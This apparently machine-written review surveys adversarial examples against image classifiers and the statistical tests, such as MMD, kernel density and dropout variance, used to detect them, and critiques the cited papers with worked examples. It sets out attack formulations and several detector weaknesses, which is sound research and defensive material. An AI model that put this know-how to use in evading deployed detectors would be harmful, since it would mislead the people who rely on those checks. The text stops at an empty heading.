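# Statistical properties of adversarial examples in hidden layers and feature attributions

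## Adversarial examples, hidden layers and how a difference is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. The best-known cases are pictures. *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) begins with a photograph of a bagel that a neural network labels a piano after a change too faint for a person to notice. Logistic regression and tree-based models have the same weakness.

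Two papers from 2013 opened the subject. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, reposted in 2017) used gradients to make inputs that evaded support vector machines and neural networks. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy and colleagues, 2013) found that tiny changes to images make image classifiers fail in the same way. Most of the work since then has gone into stronger attacks and stronger defences. A smaller group of researchers has asked the statistical question of whether the numbers a network computes from an adversarial example differ in some regular way from those it computes from natural inputs, which are inputs that come from the ordinary data source without tampering.

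They have looked mainly at the values that the network's intermediate layers produce and at feature attributions. A feature attribution scores how much each input feature (each pixel, say) contributed to one prediction.

### From input to prediction

A neural network is a chain of functions. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) writes a classifier as F = softmax ∘ Fₙ ∘ … ∘ F₁, where F₁ receives the input. A typical layer multiplies the vector it receives by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each entry and applies a simple non-linear function, most often the ReLU, max(0, v), which replaces negative numbers with zero. The hidden-layer output for an input is the vector produced by a layer between the input and the prediction. The last layer before the softmax produces the logits, written Z(x), which are one score per class. The softmax turns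 the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1 by dividing exp(Zᵢ) for each class by the sum of these exponentials over all classes. The predicted class is the one with the highest score.

Suppose a made-up network has two inputs, x = (0.5, 0.2). The first hidden unit computes 2(0.5) − 0.2 = 0.8 and the second computes −0.5 + 0.2 = −0.3, which the ReLU turns into 0, so the hidden-layer output is (0.8, 0). If class A's logit is twice the first unit's output and class B's logit equals that output, the logits are 1.6 and 0.8. The softmax gives 0.69 to A and 0.31 to B, so the network predicts A. In this literature, "confidence" usually means the predicted class's softmax score, here 0.69, though Li and colleagues caution that such scores very often are not probabilities.

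The network that Carlini and Wagner trained on handwritten digits takes 784 pixel values as input. Its last two hidden layers have 200 units each and are followed by ten logits. Each of these two layers therefore represents an image as a point in 200-dimensional space, and hidden-layer statistics describe where such points fall.

### Two ways to pose the attack

The definition in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) requires that the altered input still resemble a valid one to a person. No algorithm can optimise for that resemblance directly, so attacks use a distance instead. Here x₀ is the natural input, y₀ is its true label and δ is the perturbation. The L₀ distance is the number of pixels that change, L₂ is the Euclidean length of δ, and L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel. On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, shifting all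 784 pixels of a digit by 0.03 gives an L₀ distance of 784, an L₂ distance of 0.84 and an L∞ distance of 0.03. Turning one pixel from black to white gives 1 on all three. Carlini and Wagner concede that none of these distances matches human perception perfectly.

One way to pose the attack fixes the distance and looks for the worst error within it:

maximise L(θ, x₀ + δ, y₀) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

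Here θ is the network's weights, ε is the perturbation budget, and L is the loss. The loss is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the score for the correct class. A correct-class score of 0.69 gives a loss of 0.37, and a score of 0.01 gives 4.6.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the fast gradient sign method, the approximate solution that needs the least computation. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every pixel by the full budget ε in that direction: x* = x₀ + ε · sign(∇L). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made projected gradient descent the standard attack. It takes many smaller steps of size α, recomputing the gradient for each step and then clipping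 each pixel back to within ε of its original value.

Repeating the gradient step makes the attack much stronger. Li and colleagues tested a network with 93.34% accuracy on natural images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. At a budget of 0.03, the one-step method reduced its accuracy to 47.61%, and projected gradient descent reduced it to 0.01%. Mądry and colleagues restarted projected gradient descent from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different perturbations but very similar losses, which led the group to conjecture that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

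The attack in this formulation returns the worst input it found within the budget, but the classifier may still label that input correctly. Strictly speaking, such an input is not an adversarial example, so anyone measuring the statistics of a batch of attacked images has to decide whether to keep it.

The other formulation goes back to Szegedy and colleagues, and it fixes the error and looks for the smallest change. Finding the nearest image that the network assigns to a chosen wrong class t is hard to do exactly, so they minimised a weighted sum of distance and loss instead. Carlini and Wagner kept this idea and replaced the loss with a penalty on the logits:

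minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · g(x₀ + δ), where g(x) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x)ᵢ − Z(x)ₜ , −κ ).

The inner difference is the largest logit among the other classes minus the target class's logit. It is positive while the attack is failing and becomes negative once the target class has the largest logit. A binary search finds the smallest weight c that still produces the misclassification.

The confidence parameter κ (kappa) sets how far past the boundary the attack goes. Once the target class leads by κ, the penalty goes flat and only the distance term still acts, pulling the image back towards the original. The solution therefore tends to settle where the lead is about κ. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), which documents a software library of attacks and defences, gives the same rule with κ added to the difference and a floor at zero. At κ = 0, which Carlini and Wagner used for their main attacks,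 the wrong class barely wins. At κ = 10, the target's softmax score is at least e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times that of any rival, which with ten classes means a confidence above 0.999. *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense* (2019) notes that confidence in the wrong class rises with κ, and the results are called high-confidence adversarial examples.

The choice of κ directly affects the statistics. An adversarial example made at κ = 0 has two nearly equal top logits, which is probably uncommon among natural inputs that a good network classifies correctly. A statistic that measures near-ties would therefore separate the two groups very well. It would stop working on examples made at κ = 10, because it measures where one attack stops rather than a general property of adversarial examples.

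### Zeros, ones and the sum of the weights

The clearest worked case needs no hidden layers. Li and colleagues trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten zeros from handwritten ones, using 5,923 images of zeros and 6,742 of ones. The model has one weight per pixel and computes a single score, wᵀx, which should be negative for a zero (label y = −1) and positive for a one (y = +1). The loss on one image is log(1 + exp(−y wᵀx)), and its gradient with respect to the image is

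−y / (1 + exp(y wᵀx)) · w.

The image affects the fraction's size but not its sign, which depends only on the label. The sign of the gradient is therefore −y · sign(w), which is the same pattern for every image of a zero and the reverse for every image of a one.

The attack ran projected gradient descent for 40 steps of size 1, with a budget of 8 on a pixel scale of 256, so ε = 8/256, or about 0.031. Because the direction never changes, eight steps push every pixel with a nonzero weight to the edge of the budget, and the other 32 do nothing (leaving aside the limits at pure black and pure white). Accuracy on the 2,115 test images fell from 99.95% to 72.96%, an increase from one mistake to 572.

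A change of 3% per pixel can do this because the changes add up in the score. The perturbed score is wᵀx + wᵀδ, and the second term is largest when every δᵢ has the same sign as its weight and uses the full budget ε. It then equals ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|); lecture notes from MIT derive the same expression. With weights of 0.5, −0.3 and 0.2 and a budget of 0.1, the perturbation that raises the score most is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1), which raises it by 0.05 + 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.1. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that if the n weights have average size m, the score moves by εmn, which grows with the number of pixels while the largest change to any one pixel stays at ε.

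Suppose all 784 weights had size 0.1. A single pixel would then move the score by 0.003, and all of them together by 2.45. If the perturbation were random noise of the same strength, with each pixel's change equally likely to be positive or negative, most of the contributions would cancel. The typical shift would be 0.0875, smaller by a factor of 28 (the square root of 784). An adversarial perturbation can be as faint as noise at each pixel and still move the score much further, because its changes line up with the weights.

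The formula also explains the 72.96% accuracy. An image is still classified correctly after the attack only if its score is on the correct side of zero by more than ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Again ignoring the limits at black and white, 72.96% of the test images meet this condition. In a similar experiment on threes and sevens, Goodfellow and colleagues used an ε of 0.25, eight times as large, and the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%.

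They also argued that deep networks fail for the same reason, because they behave too much like linear models. The evidence for this is mixed. Carlini and Wagner tracked the target logit along the straight line from an image to its adversarial version, for the first 1,000 test images of two datasets, and found that it changed mostly linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) split such lines into the exact pieces on which a network is linear. An image and its fast-gradient-sign counterpart did not share a piece, and the line between them crossed more pieces than a line in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear explanation. The two findings could both be true, since a curve made of many slight bends can still correlate strongly with a straight line. But the formula is exact only for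 linear models and is at best a rough guide for deep networks.

### Scoring a detector

A detection statistic is a number, computed from one input or a batch of inputs, that is meant to separate adversarial inputs from natural ones. A detector is a rule that flags an input when the statistic passes a threshold. Its true positive rate is the share of adversarial examples it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of natural inputs it flags.

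A detector might score five natural inputs at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and four adversarial examples at 3.5, 5, 7 and 8, where higher means more suspicious. A threshold of 4.5 catches three of the four adversarial examples and wrongly flags one natural input, for a true positive rate of 75% and a false positive rate of 20%. Raising the threshold to 6.5 removes the false alarm but catches only two of the four adversarial examples, or 50%. Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve.

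The area under that curve, the AUC, is the probability that a random adversarial example scores as more suspicious than a random natural input. The scores above make 20 such pairs, and the adversarial example scores as more suspicious in 17 of them, so the AUC is 17/20, or 0.85. A useless statistic has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1.

The AUC can make a detector look better than it would be in practice, because it averages over all thresholds, including ones nobody would use. Li and colleagues report a detector with an AUC of 0.945 that caught only 6.8% of adversarial examples when they held the false-alarm rate to 1%.

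Researchers usually run these measurements on small, old image collections. MNIST has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels in shades of grey (784 numbers). CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs in ten classes, each 32 by 32 pixels in colour (3,072 numbers). CIFAR-100 has the same size and format but 100 classes. The Inception v3 network, which Carlini and Wagner attacked on the much larger ImageNet collection, takes 268,203 numbers as input, and they could make it misclassify images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. The number of test images also matters, because a false positive rate of 1% on 10,000 images is based on 100 of them, and a rate of 0.1% on ten.

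### A "rather sparse" literature

Li and colleagues wrote their review for *The American Statistician*, hoping to draw statisticians into the field. In its conclusion, they put the statistical properties of adversarial examples first among the open directions. They argued that these properties could guide stronger attacks and defences, and that work on them was so far "rather sparse". They named three exceptions. Lee and colleagues (2018) studied the distribution of adversarial examples' hidden-layer outputs. Raghuram and colleagues (2020) studied the variance of the hidden output, according to the conclusion, but the review's section on detection describes their work as a joint statistical test that pools information from several layers. Yang and colleagues (2020) studied feature attributions.

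"Sparse" is debatable even on the review's own evidence. Its section on detection cites five papers on the characteristics of adversarial examples, but only two of them, Lee et al. and Raghuram et al., reappear among the exceptions. The claim is easier to defend if it refers only to work that studied these properties for their own sake, since all five papers used their findings to build a detector.

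## What it means for adversarial examples to have a different distribution

An attack turns the distribution of natural inputs, P, into a distribution of adversarial examples, Q. Drawing an input from P and running the attack on it gives one draw from Q. Q depends on the attack, the model, the perturbation budget and the rule for deciding which attempts to keep.

The rule about attempts matters most when an attack often fails. Li and colleagues' one-step attack on CIFAR-10 left nearly half of the images correctly classified, so keeping all of its output would give a batch that was only about half adversarial. The rule hardly matters for projected gradient descent, which fooled the network on almost every image. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, kept only attacked images whose originals the network had classified correctly.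 That is sensible, but it removes the hard images from the adversarial batch. Unless the natural batch is filtered the same way, the two batches could differ slightly even with zero perturbation.

The distribution of adversarial examples, Q, also depends on the attack. In *FeatureLens*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers to separate attacked from clean images using 51 measurements of each image. The classifiers were 97.8% to 99.75% accurate on the kind of attack used in training and 86.17% to 99.6% accurate on other kinds, so what a classifier learns about one attack's Q applies only partly to another's.

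### Unusual, wrong and adversarial

A detector can also flag inputs that are not adversarial. A noisy input has a random perturbation that does not depend on the model, and the model usually still classifies it correctly. An out-of-distribution input comes from a different source, such as a photograph of a shoe given to a digit classifier. A naturally misclassified input is an unmodified draw from P that the model gets wrong. Li and colleagues' network made about 670 such mistakes on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. An experiment that compares adversarial examples only with clean, correctly classified images cannot show whether a statistic responds to the attack, to perturbation of any kind, or to the wrong prediction.

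The choice of groups to compare also matters. Suppose one hidden unit outputs 0 for every cat and 10 for every dog, the network predicts "dog" when that output is above 5, and natural data are half cats and half dogs. An attack raises every cat to 6 and lowers every dog to 4, so the network gets all of them wrong.

- Pooling everything, the natural outputs are half 0 and half 10, and the adversarial outputs are half 4 and half 6. The averages are both 5, but the adversarial outputs are much less spread out.
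- Within a predicted class, the inputs that the network labels "dog" have an output of 10 if they are natural and 6 if they are adversarial.
- Comparing each adversarial example with its own original, every output has moved by 6.

Suppose a stronger attack moves every cat to 10 and every dog to 0. The pooled outputs are the same as before the attack, and so are the outputs within each predicted class. Only a comparison with the originals still shows a difference, and a defender does not have them. Some papers report how far an attack moves hidden-layer outputs, but a detector may therefore be unable to use that measurement.

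### The argument that the distributions must differ

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, argued that adversarial examples must have a different distribution from the training data, whatever the attack. The argument goes like this:

1. Each class has a real distribution, and a classifier trained on finitely many examples learns only an approximation to it.
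2. The adversarial examples of a class form a distribution of their own.
3. This distribution is consistent with the real one, because a slightly altered 3 is still a 3.
4. It cannot equal the learned distribution, because the classifier would then classify the adversarial examples correctly.
5. A consistent statistical test detects any difference between two distributions once the samples are large enough, so it will detect this one.

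Step 4 is the weak point. Grosse and colleagues use one symbol both for the distribution that the classifier has learned and for the training data that their test later takes as its reference. A wrong prediction does show a mismatch between what the classifier learned and the true labels. It does not show that the input is unusual among natural inputs. Under the stronger attack on cats and dogs, the network gets everything wrong, yet a test on the hidden unit's outputs has nothing to find, because the error is entirely in how the outputs pair up with the true labels and the test does not use the labels. (The images themselves might still differ. Whether an attack can remove the difference everywhere is a separate question.)

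Step 3 doesn't help either. If "consistent with" meant "equal to", adversarial data would be indistinguishable from fresh natural data, and detection would be impossible. If it means only that an altered image of a 3 is a possible image of a 3, the argument doesn't establish whether Q differs from P, and the evidence for a difference has to come from the experiments.

Even when Q differs from P, step 5 does not guarantee that a statistic can identify individual adversarial examples. Suppose a statistic is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, with a mean of 0 for natural inputs and 0.2 for adversarial examples. With 1,000 inputs from each group, the gap between the two averages is about 4.5 standard errors, which leaves little doubt that the groups differ. But the AUC is only 0.56, so the statistic is little better than guessing on any single input. Grosse and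 colleagues accept that their test can show that a batch contains an attack but not which inputs the attacker altered. They built a second detector for single inputs by training the classifier with an extra "adversarial" class.

A test is consistent if its power, the probability that it detects a difference when there is one, approaches 1 as the samples grow. Consistency does not determine how many inputs the test needs. In the example above, a one-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate needs about 310 inputs per group to reach 80% power. If the shift were 0.02 instead of 0.2, it would need about 31,000 per group.

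### Maximum mean discrepancy

The test that Grosse and colleagues chose uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between distributions that Gretton and colleagues developed. It looks for the function whose average differs most between the two groups:

MMD(P, Q) = max over f of | average of f under P − average of f under Q |.

With no restriction on f, this would be useless on finite samples, since a wiggly enough function can separate any two sets of points. Gretton and colleagues restricted f to functions built from a kernel k(a, b), which measures how similar two inputs are. The maximum then has a simple form:

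MMD² = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2 E k(x, y),

where x and x′ are independent natural inputs, y and y′ are independent adversarial ones, and E stands for the average. It is the average similarity within each group, added up, minus twice the average similarity across groups. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel, k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2σ²). The bandwidth σ sets how close two inputs must be to count as similar.

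In the weaker attack on cats and dogs, the natural outputs are 0 and 10 and the adversarial outputs are 4 and 6. With a bandwidth of σ = 2, the average similarity is 0.5 within the natural group, 0.803 within the adversarial group and 0.073 across groups. So MMD² = 0.5 + 0.803 − 0.146 = 1.16, even though both groups have the same average output. Under the stronger attack, MMD² is exactly 0. If the bandwidth is raised to σ = 100, every output counts as similar to every other, and MMD² for the weaker attack falls to about 0.000004, which is above zero but too small to distinguish from sampling noise in any realistic batch.

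A permutation test checks whether a measured value is large by mixing the two batches and splitting them again at random. If both batches came from one distribution, the original split should give a value typical of the random splits. Suppose the natural batch is {0, 0, 10, 10} and the adversarial batch is {4, 4, 6, 6}. There are 70 ways to divide these eight values into two groups of four. Only two of them, the original split and its mirror image, give an MMD² as large as 1.16. The p-value is therefore 2/70, or 0.029, and a test at the 5% level rejects the hypothesis that the distributions are equal. Real batches have too many splits to list, so researchers use a random sample of them.

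### From batches of 50 to batches of 10

Grosse and colleagues applied a Gaussian-kernel test to the inputs rather than to hidden layers. They used the MNIST digits, a set of Android apps labelled as malware or harmless, and a medical dataset for breast cancer. They counted an attack as "confidently" detected at a given batch size if the test rejected in all 200 repetitions. On the digits, the test needed batches of 50 to do this for the fast gradient sign method, 10 for an attack on a support vector machine, and 100 for an attack that changes about 16 pixels of each digit. Even batches of 500 were not enough for an attack on decision trees that changes about one pixel. The test accepted natural data about 95% of the time, as it should at a 5% significance level.

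These are good results, but some of the attacks were easy to detect. The budget for the fast gradient sign method on the digits was 0.275, which changes pixels by more than a quarter of the distance from black to white. The malware features can only be 0 or 1, but the same attack gives them fractional values, which Grosse and colleagues admit are easy to spot without a test.

They also measured the MMD between the training digits and several altered versions of the digits, in sets of 1,000:

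| Compared with the training digits | MMD |
|---|---|
| Unaltered test digits | 0.105 |
| Decision-tree attack (about 1 pixel) | 0.100 |
| Saliency-map attack (about 20 pixels) | 0.140 |
| Fast gradient sign method, budget 0.07 | 0.281 |
| Mirror images | 0.306 |
| Fast gradient sign method, budget 0.275 | 0.603 |
| Subsampled images | 2.159 |

Mirroring a digit changes the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) more than an attack with a budget of 0.07 does, and subsampling changes it more than three times as much as the strongest attack listed. The MMD measures how far the distribution of pixels has shifted, not whether the change was meant to cause an error.

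Grosse and colleagues also ran the test one class at a time, which reduced the minimum batch size for the saliency-map attack on digits from 100 to 50. They compared adversarial examples either with the class they came from or with the class the model assigned to them. It is unclear which comparison is stronger, because the paper's text and its table of minimum batch sizes disagree. They write that using the assigned class generally works better, as one would expect from a test on pixels, since an altered 3 that the model labels 8 still looks like a 3. In the table, however, the test using the original class succeeded on decision trees with 50 digits, while the test using the assigned class failed. A comparison with the assigned class would probably also detect ordinary mistakes, because a natural 3 that the model labels 8 looks out of place among the 8s too.

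Gao and colleagues recount that Carlini and Wagner soon found the MMD test usually failed to tell adversarial from natural data. Gao and colleagues repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 with six attacks and saw the same failure. They blamed the kernel, which compared raw pixels, and the bandwidth, which nobody had tuned, rather than concluding that the distributions were the same. They also pointed out that shuffling is valid only if the inputs are independent. An attacker who makes four adversarial images from one photograph breaks that assumption, and the test then raises too many false alarms.

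Their replacement builds the kernel from hidden-layer outputs:

k(x, y) = [(1 − ε₀) · s(x, y) + ε₀] · q(x, y).

Here, s is a Gaussian kernel on the outputs of a layer just before the logits, q is a Gaussian kernel on the images, and ε₀ is a number between 0 and 1 (unrelated to the perturbation budget). The ε₀ and q terms ensure that the MMD is zero only when the two distributions are equal. Gao and colleagues tuned ε₀ and both bandwidths to maximise MMD² divided by its standard deviation, which largely determines the test's power in large samples. They also replaced shuffling with a resampling method that allows for dependent inputs.

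With batches of 500 and perturbation budgets from 6/255 to 20/255, this test had the highest detection rate of those compared. It also beat a tuned pixel kernel that used the same resampling method, so the gain did not come from tuning and resampling alone. Natural and adversarial populations seem easier to tell apart in a late hidden layer than in the pixels. However, the tuning used a separate set of 500 adversarial images, so a defender would need a good supply of suspicious inputs before running the test.

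Wimalasuriya and Tragoudas (October 2025), in *A Statistical Method for Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Attack Detection with Compressive Sensing Comparison*, tried to avoid needing a batch of images by making one from a single image. They add random noise to many copies of the image, average the copies' outputs in the layer before the softmax, and compare the result with the average for each class using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(a, b) = Σ aᵢ ln(aᵢ/bᵢ). For a = (0.5, 0.5) and b = (0.9, 0.1), KL(a, b) is 0.51 and KL(b, a) is 0.37, and they use the mean of the two, 0.44. They repeat the procedure with a second network trained on compressed images, because compression removes much of an adversarial perturbation. If the two networks' distances to the classes differ by more than a threshold, the method flags the image.

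The method flagged 97% to 100% of attacked images across seven attacks and three datasets. However, Wimalasuriya and Tragoudas set the threshold so that every clean test image passed, which makes the false positive rate on those images zero by construction. Their fast-gradient-sign attack on CIFAR-10, at a budget of 0.02, left the network's accuracy at 62.72%, yet the method flagged 100% of the images from that attack. If both figures come from the same images, the network still classified most of the flagged images correctly, and the method was detecting perturbations rather than adversarial examples in the strict sense. Noisy copies of one image show how a network behaves around that image, but they are not a sample of Q.

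Zhou, Tian and colleagues returned to real batches in *USAD* (June 2026) and tried to make them smaller. They measured the power of Gao and colleagues' test against projected gradient descent with a budget of 4/255 on CIFAR-10, and found that it fell from 0.832 with batches of 50 to 0.292 with batches of 10. They argue that MMD responds mainly to a shift in the mean of the hidden-layer outputs (in the kernel's feature space) and only weakly to a change in their spread.

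Their alternative, variance discrepancy, compares the spreads directly. With a Gaussian kernel, the spread of a group is 1 minus the average similarity between two of its members. For the weaker attack on cats and dogs, the spread is 0.5 in the natural group and 0.197 in the adversarial group, so the statistic, which is the squared difference, is 0.092. USAD combines this with a measure of how the hidden-layer outputs vary when the input receives random noise. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, variance discrepancy alone had a power of 1.000 with ten images.

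That number is for one network. With the same attack and budget and batches of 50, the power of variance discrepancy was 1.000 on a ResNet-18, 0.844 on one wide residual network and 0.321 on another. The combined test had a power of at least 0.959 on all three. So even the direction in which Q differs from P depends on the model, and a statistic designed for one kind of difference can miss another.

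The batches in those experiments also contained only adversarial examples. Zhou and colleagues show that when only part of a batch is attacked, halving that share means a test needs roughly four times as many effective samples to keep the same power. At a budget of 8/255 with a 10% share, USAD's power was 0.650 for batches of 50 and 0.961 for batches of 1,000. With a 1% share, its power was only 0.067 even for batches of 1,000, barely above the 5% false-alarm rate.

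Zhou and colleagues state that they test whether two distributions are equal, not whether an input is adversarial. They ran USAD's two components on CIFAR-10.1, a set of newer natural photographs that resemble CIFAR-10. At a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, the components flagged 7.77% and 9.75% of the batches. A higher threshold could still separate these batches almost perfectly from attacked ones, but setting it requires knowing in advance how much natural change to expect.

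### Do adversarial examples leave the data manifold?

Zhou and colleagues hypothesize that the spread changes because attacks push inputs off the data manifold, the thin surface where natural data lie within the space of all possible inputs. Most random choices of 784 pixel values look like static, so digits occupy very little of that space. If the hypothesis is right, it would explain why so many different statistics detect adversarial examples.

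*A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) makes the geometric case that adversarial examples lie off the data manifold. A classifier only has to separate the classes on the manifold, and the training data do little to constrain its boundary elsewhere. Suppose one class sits at (−1, 0) and the other at (1, 0), and natural data never vary in the second coordinate. The boundary x₁ = 0 separates them, and an attacker has to move a point by 1 to cross it. The tilted boundary x₁ + 10x₂ = 0 separates them just as well, but it passes within 0.1 of both points. The shortest path to it from (1, 0) ends at about (0.99, −0.10), so nearly all of the movement is in the coordinate that never varies in natural data. A random perturbation in a space with thousands of dimensions is unlikely to point that way, which fits the finding that networks withstand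 random noise much better than attacks.

Tanay and Griffin also dispute Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation that many tiny changes add up in a high-dimensional linear score, because the score itself grows with the number of pixels, as the change does. They enlarged MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier on each version. The perturbation that caused a 99% error rate grew from 4.6 to 31 in L₂ distance, roughly in proportion to the width of the image, and was no less visible to a person.

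In another experiment, the left half of every image was random noise and the right half was either all black or all white. A linear classifier learned to use only the right half. Pushing an image across the boundary turned the black half grey and then white, which produced a member of the other class. A linear model with 10,000 inputs therefore does not necessarily have adversarial examples.

Tanay and Griffin make a good case that off-manifold adversarial examples can exist and that high dimension alone does not produce them. Their case is weaker for deep networks, because their mathematics covers linear classifiers and they call their picture of the general case a severe oversimplification. Even among linear classifiers, the pattern doesn't always hold. The perturbation that turns 3s into 7s looks much like the difference between the average 3 and the average 7, and natural digits do vary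 in that direction.

The distance from adversarial examples to the image manifold also depends on how the network was trained. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) measured the distance from adversarial examples to their projections onto an estimate of the manifold. The distance was smaller for networks trained on adversarial examples, and smaller still when the training used stronger attacks. The paper conjectures that this training removes the tilt from the decision boundary. Random noise also takes images off the manifold, but usually doesn't change the prediction.

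Other adversarial examples stay on the data manifold. In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) built a dataset from two spheres with the same centre in 500 dimensions, one for each class, so they knew the manifold exactly. They trained networks that made no errors on millions of random points. An attack that could move a point only along its own sphere still found misclassified points close to correctly classified ones. Testing whether a point lies on the manifold could not detect these errors, because they all lie on it.

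The manifold of real images is unknown, so Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, approximated it with generative models, which learn to produce new images like those in the training data. They searched the images that these models could produce for classification errors and found some. They also found that ordinary attacks, which are not restricted to these images, tend to leave the approximate manifold. The off-manifold hypothesis therefore fairly describes common attacks on ordinary networks, but not all adversarial examples. On-manifold examples could still have a different distribution from P, since two distributions can cover the same surface with different densities. A detector would then have to estimate densities along the surface instead of looking for points outside it.

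In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) perturbed natural images so that a network assigned each one to a different class, then relabelled each image with that class. To a person, the images look mislabelled, with cats marked as dogs. The researchers trained a new network only on these images, and it classified unaltered photographs correctly far more often than chance. The new network could only have learned this from the perturbations, so the perturbations must contain patterns that also predict the correct labels of natural images.

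Ilyas and colleagues call such patterns non-robust features. With labels y = ±1, a feature f is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, and it is non-robust if an attacker can make that average negative within the budget. Suppose f equals 0.1y on 90% of images and −0.1y on the rest. The average of y·f(x) is 0.08, so the feature helps predict the label. If an attacker can lower y·f(x) by 0.2 on every image, the average falls to −0.12 and the feature indicates the wrong class on average.

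This makes it harder to treat adversarial examples as inputs full of meaningless noise. If a perturbation adds real evidence for the wrong class, some hidden-layer outputs may move to where natural members of that class lie, as in the stronger attack on cats and dogs. The combination of a cat's shape with faint patterns typical of dogs would still be unusual. A statistic that only checks whether an input has the features of its predicted class could easily miss this combination, but one that compares different kinds of evidence about the same input would be more likely to detect it.

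## Distance from the training classes in hidden layers

The most direct way to check whether an input resembles its predicted class is to compare its hidden-layer output with those of the class's training images. In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) assumed that attacks push images off the data manifold. If such an attack makes a network label a cat "dog", the altered image's hidden-layer output should lie in a region that contains few outputs from real dog images.

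### Kernel density and dropout uncertainty

They measured this with a kernel density estimate in the last hidden layer. If φ(x) is that layer's output for an input x, and the network predicts class t, the density is

K(x) = Σ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ²), summed over the training images xᵢ of class t.

Each term is a Gaussian kernel, like the one in the MMD test. A low sum is suspicious because it means few training images of the class are nearby.

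The density estimate depends heavily on the bandwidth σ. Suppose three training dogs have outputs of 9, 10 and 11 on a single hidden unit, and an adversarial cat has an output of 6. With σ = 1, the density is 1.74 at 10 and 0.0001 at 6, so the cat stands out. With σ = 0.1, a natural dog at 10.5 also has a density of almost zero, because it falls between two training points. With σ = 100, the density is about 3 at both 10 and 6. The usual choice is the bandwidth that gives the training data the highest likelihood.

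In a small test on digits, Feinman and colleagues tracked the density during an attack. The density for the true class fell while that for the wrong class rose, and the two usually crossed near the step where the prediction changed. They expected adversarial examples to move towards the wrong class without quite reaching it. An example that lands very close to the wrong class would still have a high density, so they added a second score for such cases.

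That score uses dropout, a training technique that switches off a random selection of hidden units on each pass. If dropout stays on after training, the predictions for one image vary from pass to pass. Feinman and colleagues ran each image 50 times and computed the variance of the class scores. Two passes with "dog" scores of 0.9 and 0.5, for example, would give a variance of 0.04 for that class. They relied on a proof by Gal and Ghahramani that training with dropout approximates a Bayesian model, so a high variance should mark regions where the network has little evidence. The score requires a network with dropout, which the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) counts as a serious limitation because batch normalisation had begun to give better results than dropout.

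On CIFAR-10, the two scores behaved as follows:

| Attack | Uncertainty above the original's | Density below the original's | AUC, both scores combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 74.7% | 70.1% | 0.72 |
| Basic iterative method, stopped at the boundary | 83.4% | 76.4% | 0.81 |
| Basic iterative method, continued past the boundary | 4.0% | 98.8% | 0.95 |
| Saliency-map attack | 93.5% | 91.5% | 0.92 |
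| Carlini–Wagner attack | 92.9% | 92.4% | 0.92 |

The basic iterative method works like projected gradient descent, and its two versions differ only in when they stop. When the attack stopped at the decision boundary, the adversarial examples usually had higher uncertainty than their originals. When it continued well past the boundary, they almost always had lower uncertainty, so a high dropout variance in that test indicated a natural image. As with the confidence parameter κ, dropout variance depends on where the attack stops. The density score still worked on these examples, which is why the combined AUC is high.

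Feinman and colleagues used a better control than many later experiments. For every attack, they made noisy images with perturbations of the same size and counted them as non-adversarial when computing the AUC. The detector therefore did more than detect that an image had been changed. With all attacks pooled, the AUC was 0.93 on MNIST, 0.86 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They did not separately report the detector's results on ordinary misclassified images. A natural image that sits between two classes probably has a high dropout variance too.

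Density estimates also become less informative as the number of dimensions grows. Suppose a layer has 200 units whose outputs vary independently with a variance of 1. The squared distance between two images of the same class then averages 400, with a standard deviation of 40. Nearly all pairs are about 20 apart, and only about one in a thousand is closer than 17. With σ = 1, even a pair 17 apart adds only exp(−289) to the density, which is effectively zero. With σ = 20, almost every pair adds between 0.27 and 0.49. The estimate is either zero nearly everywhere or nearly flat, because no image has close neighbours.

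Real hidden-layer outputs are less spread out than this, since most of their variance lies in a few directions. This makes the density easier to estimate, but the kernel's Euclidean distance then mostly reflects those few directions and barely changes when an output shifts in any other direction.

### The Mahalanobis score

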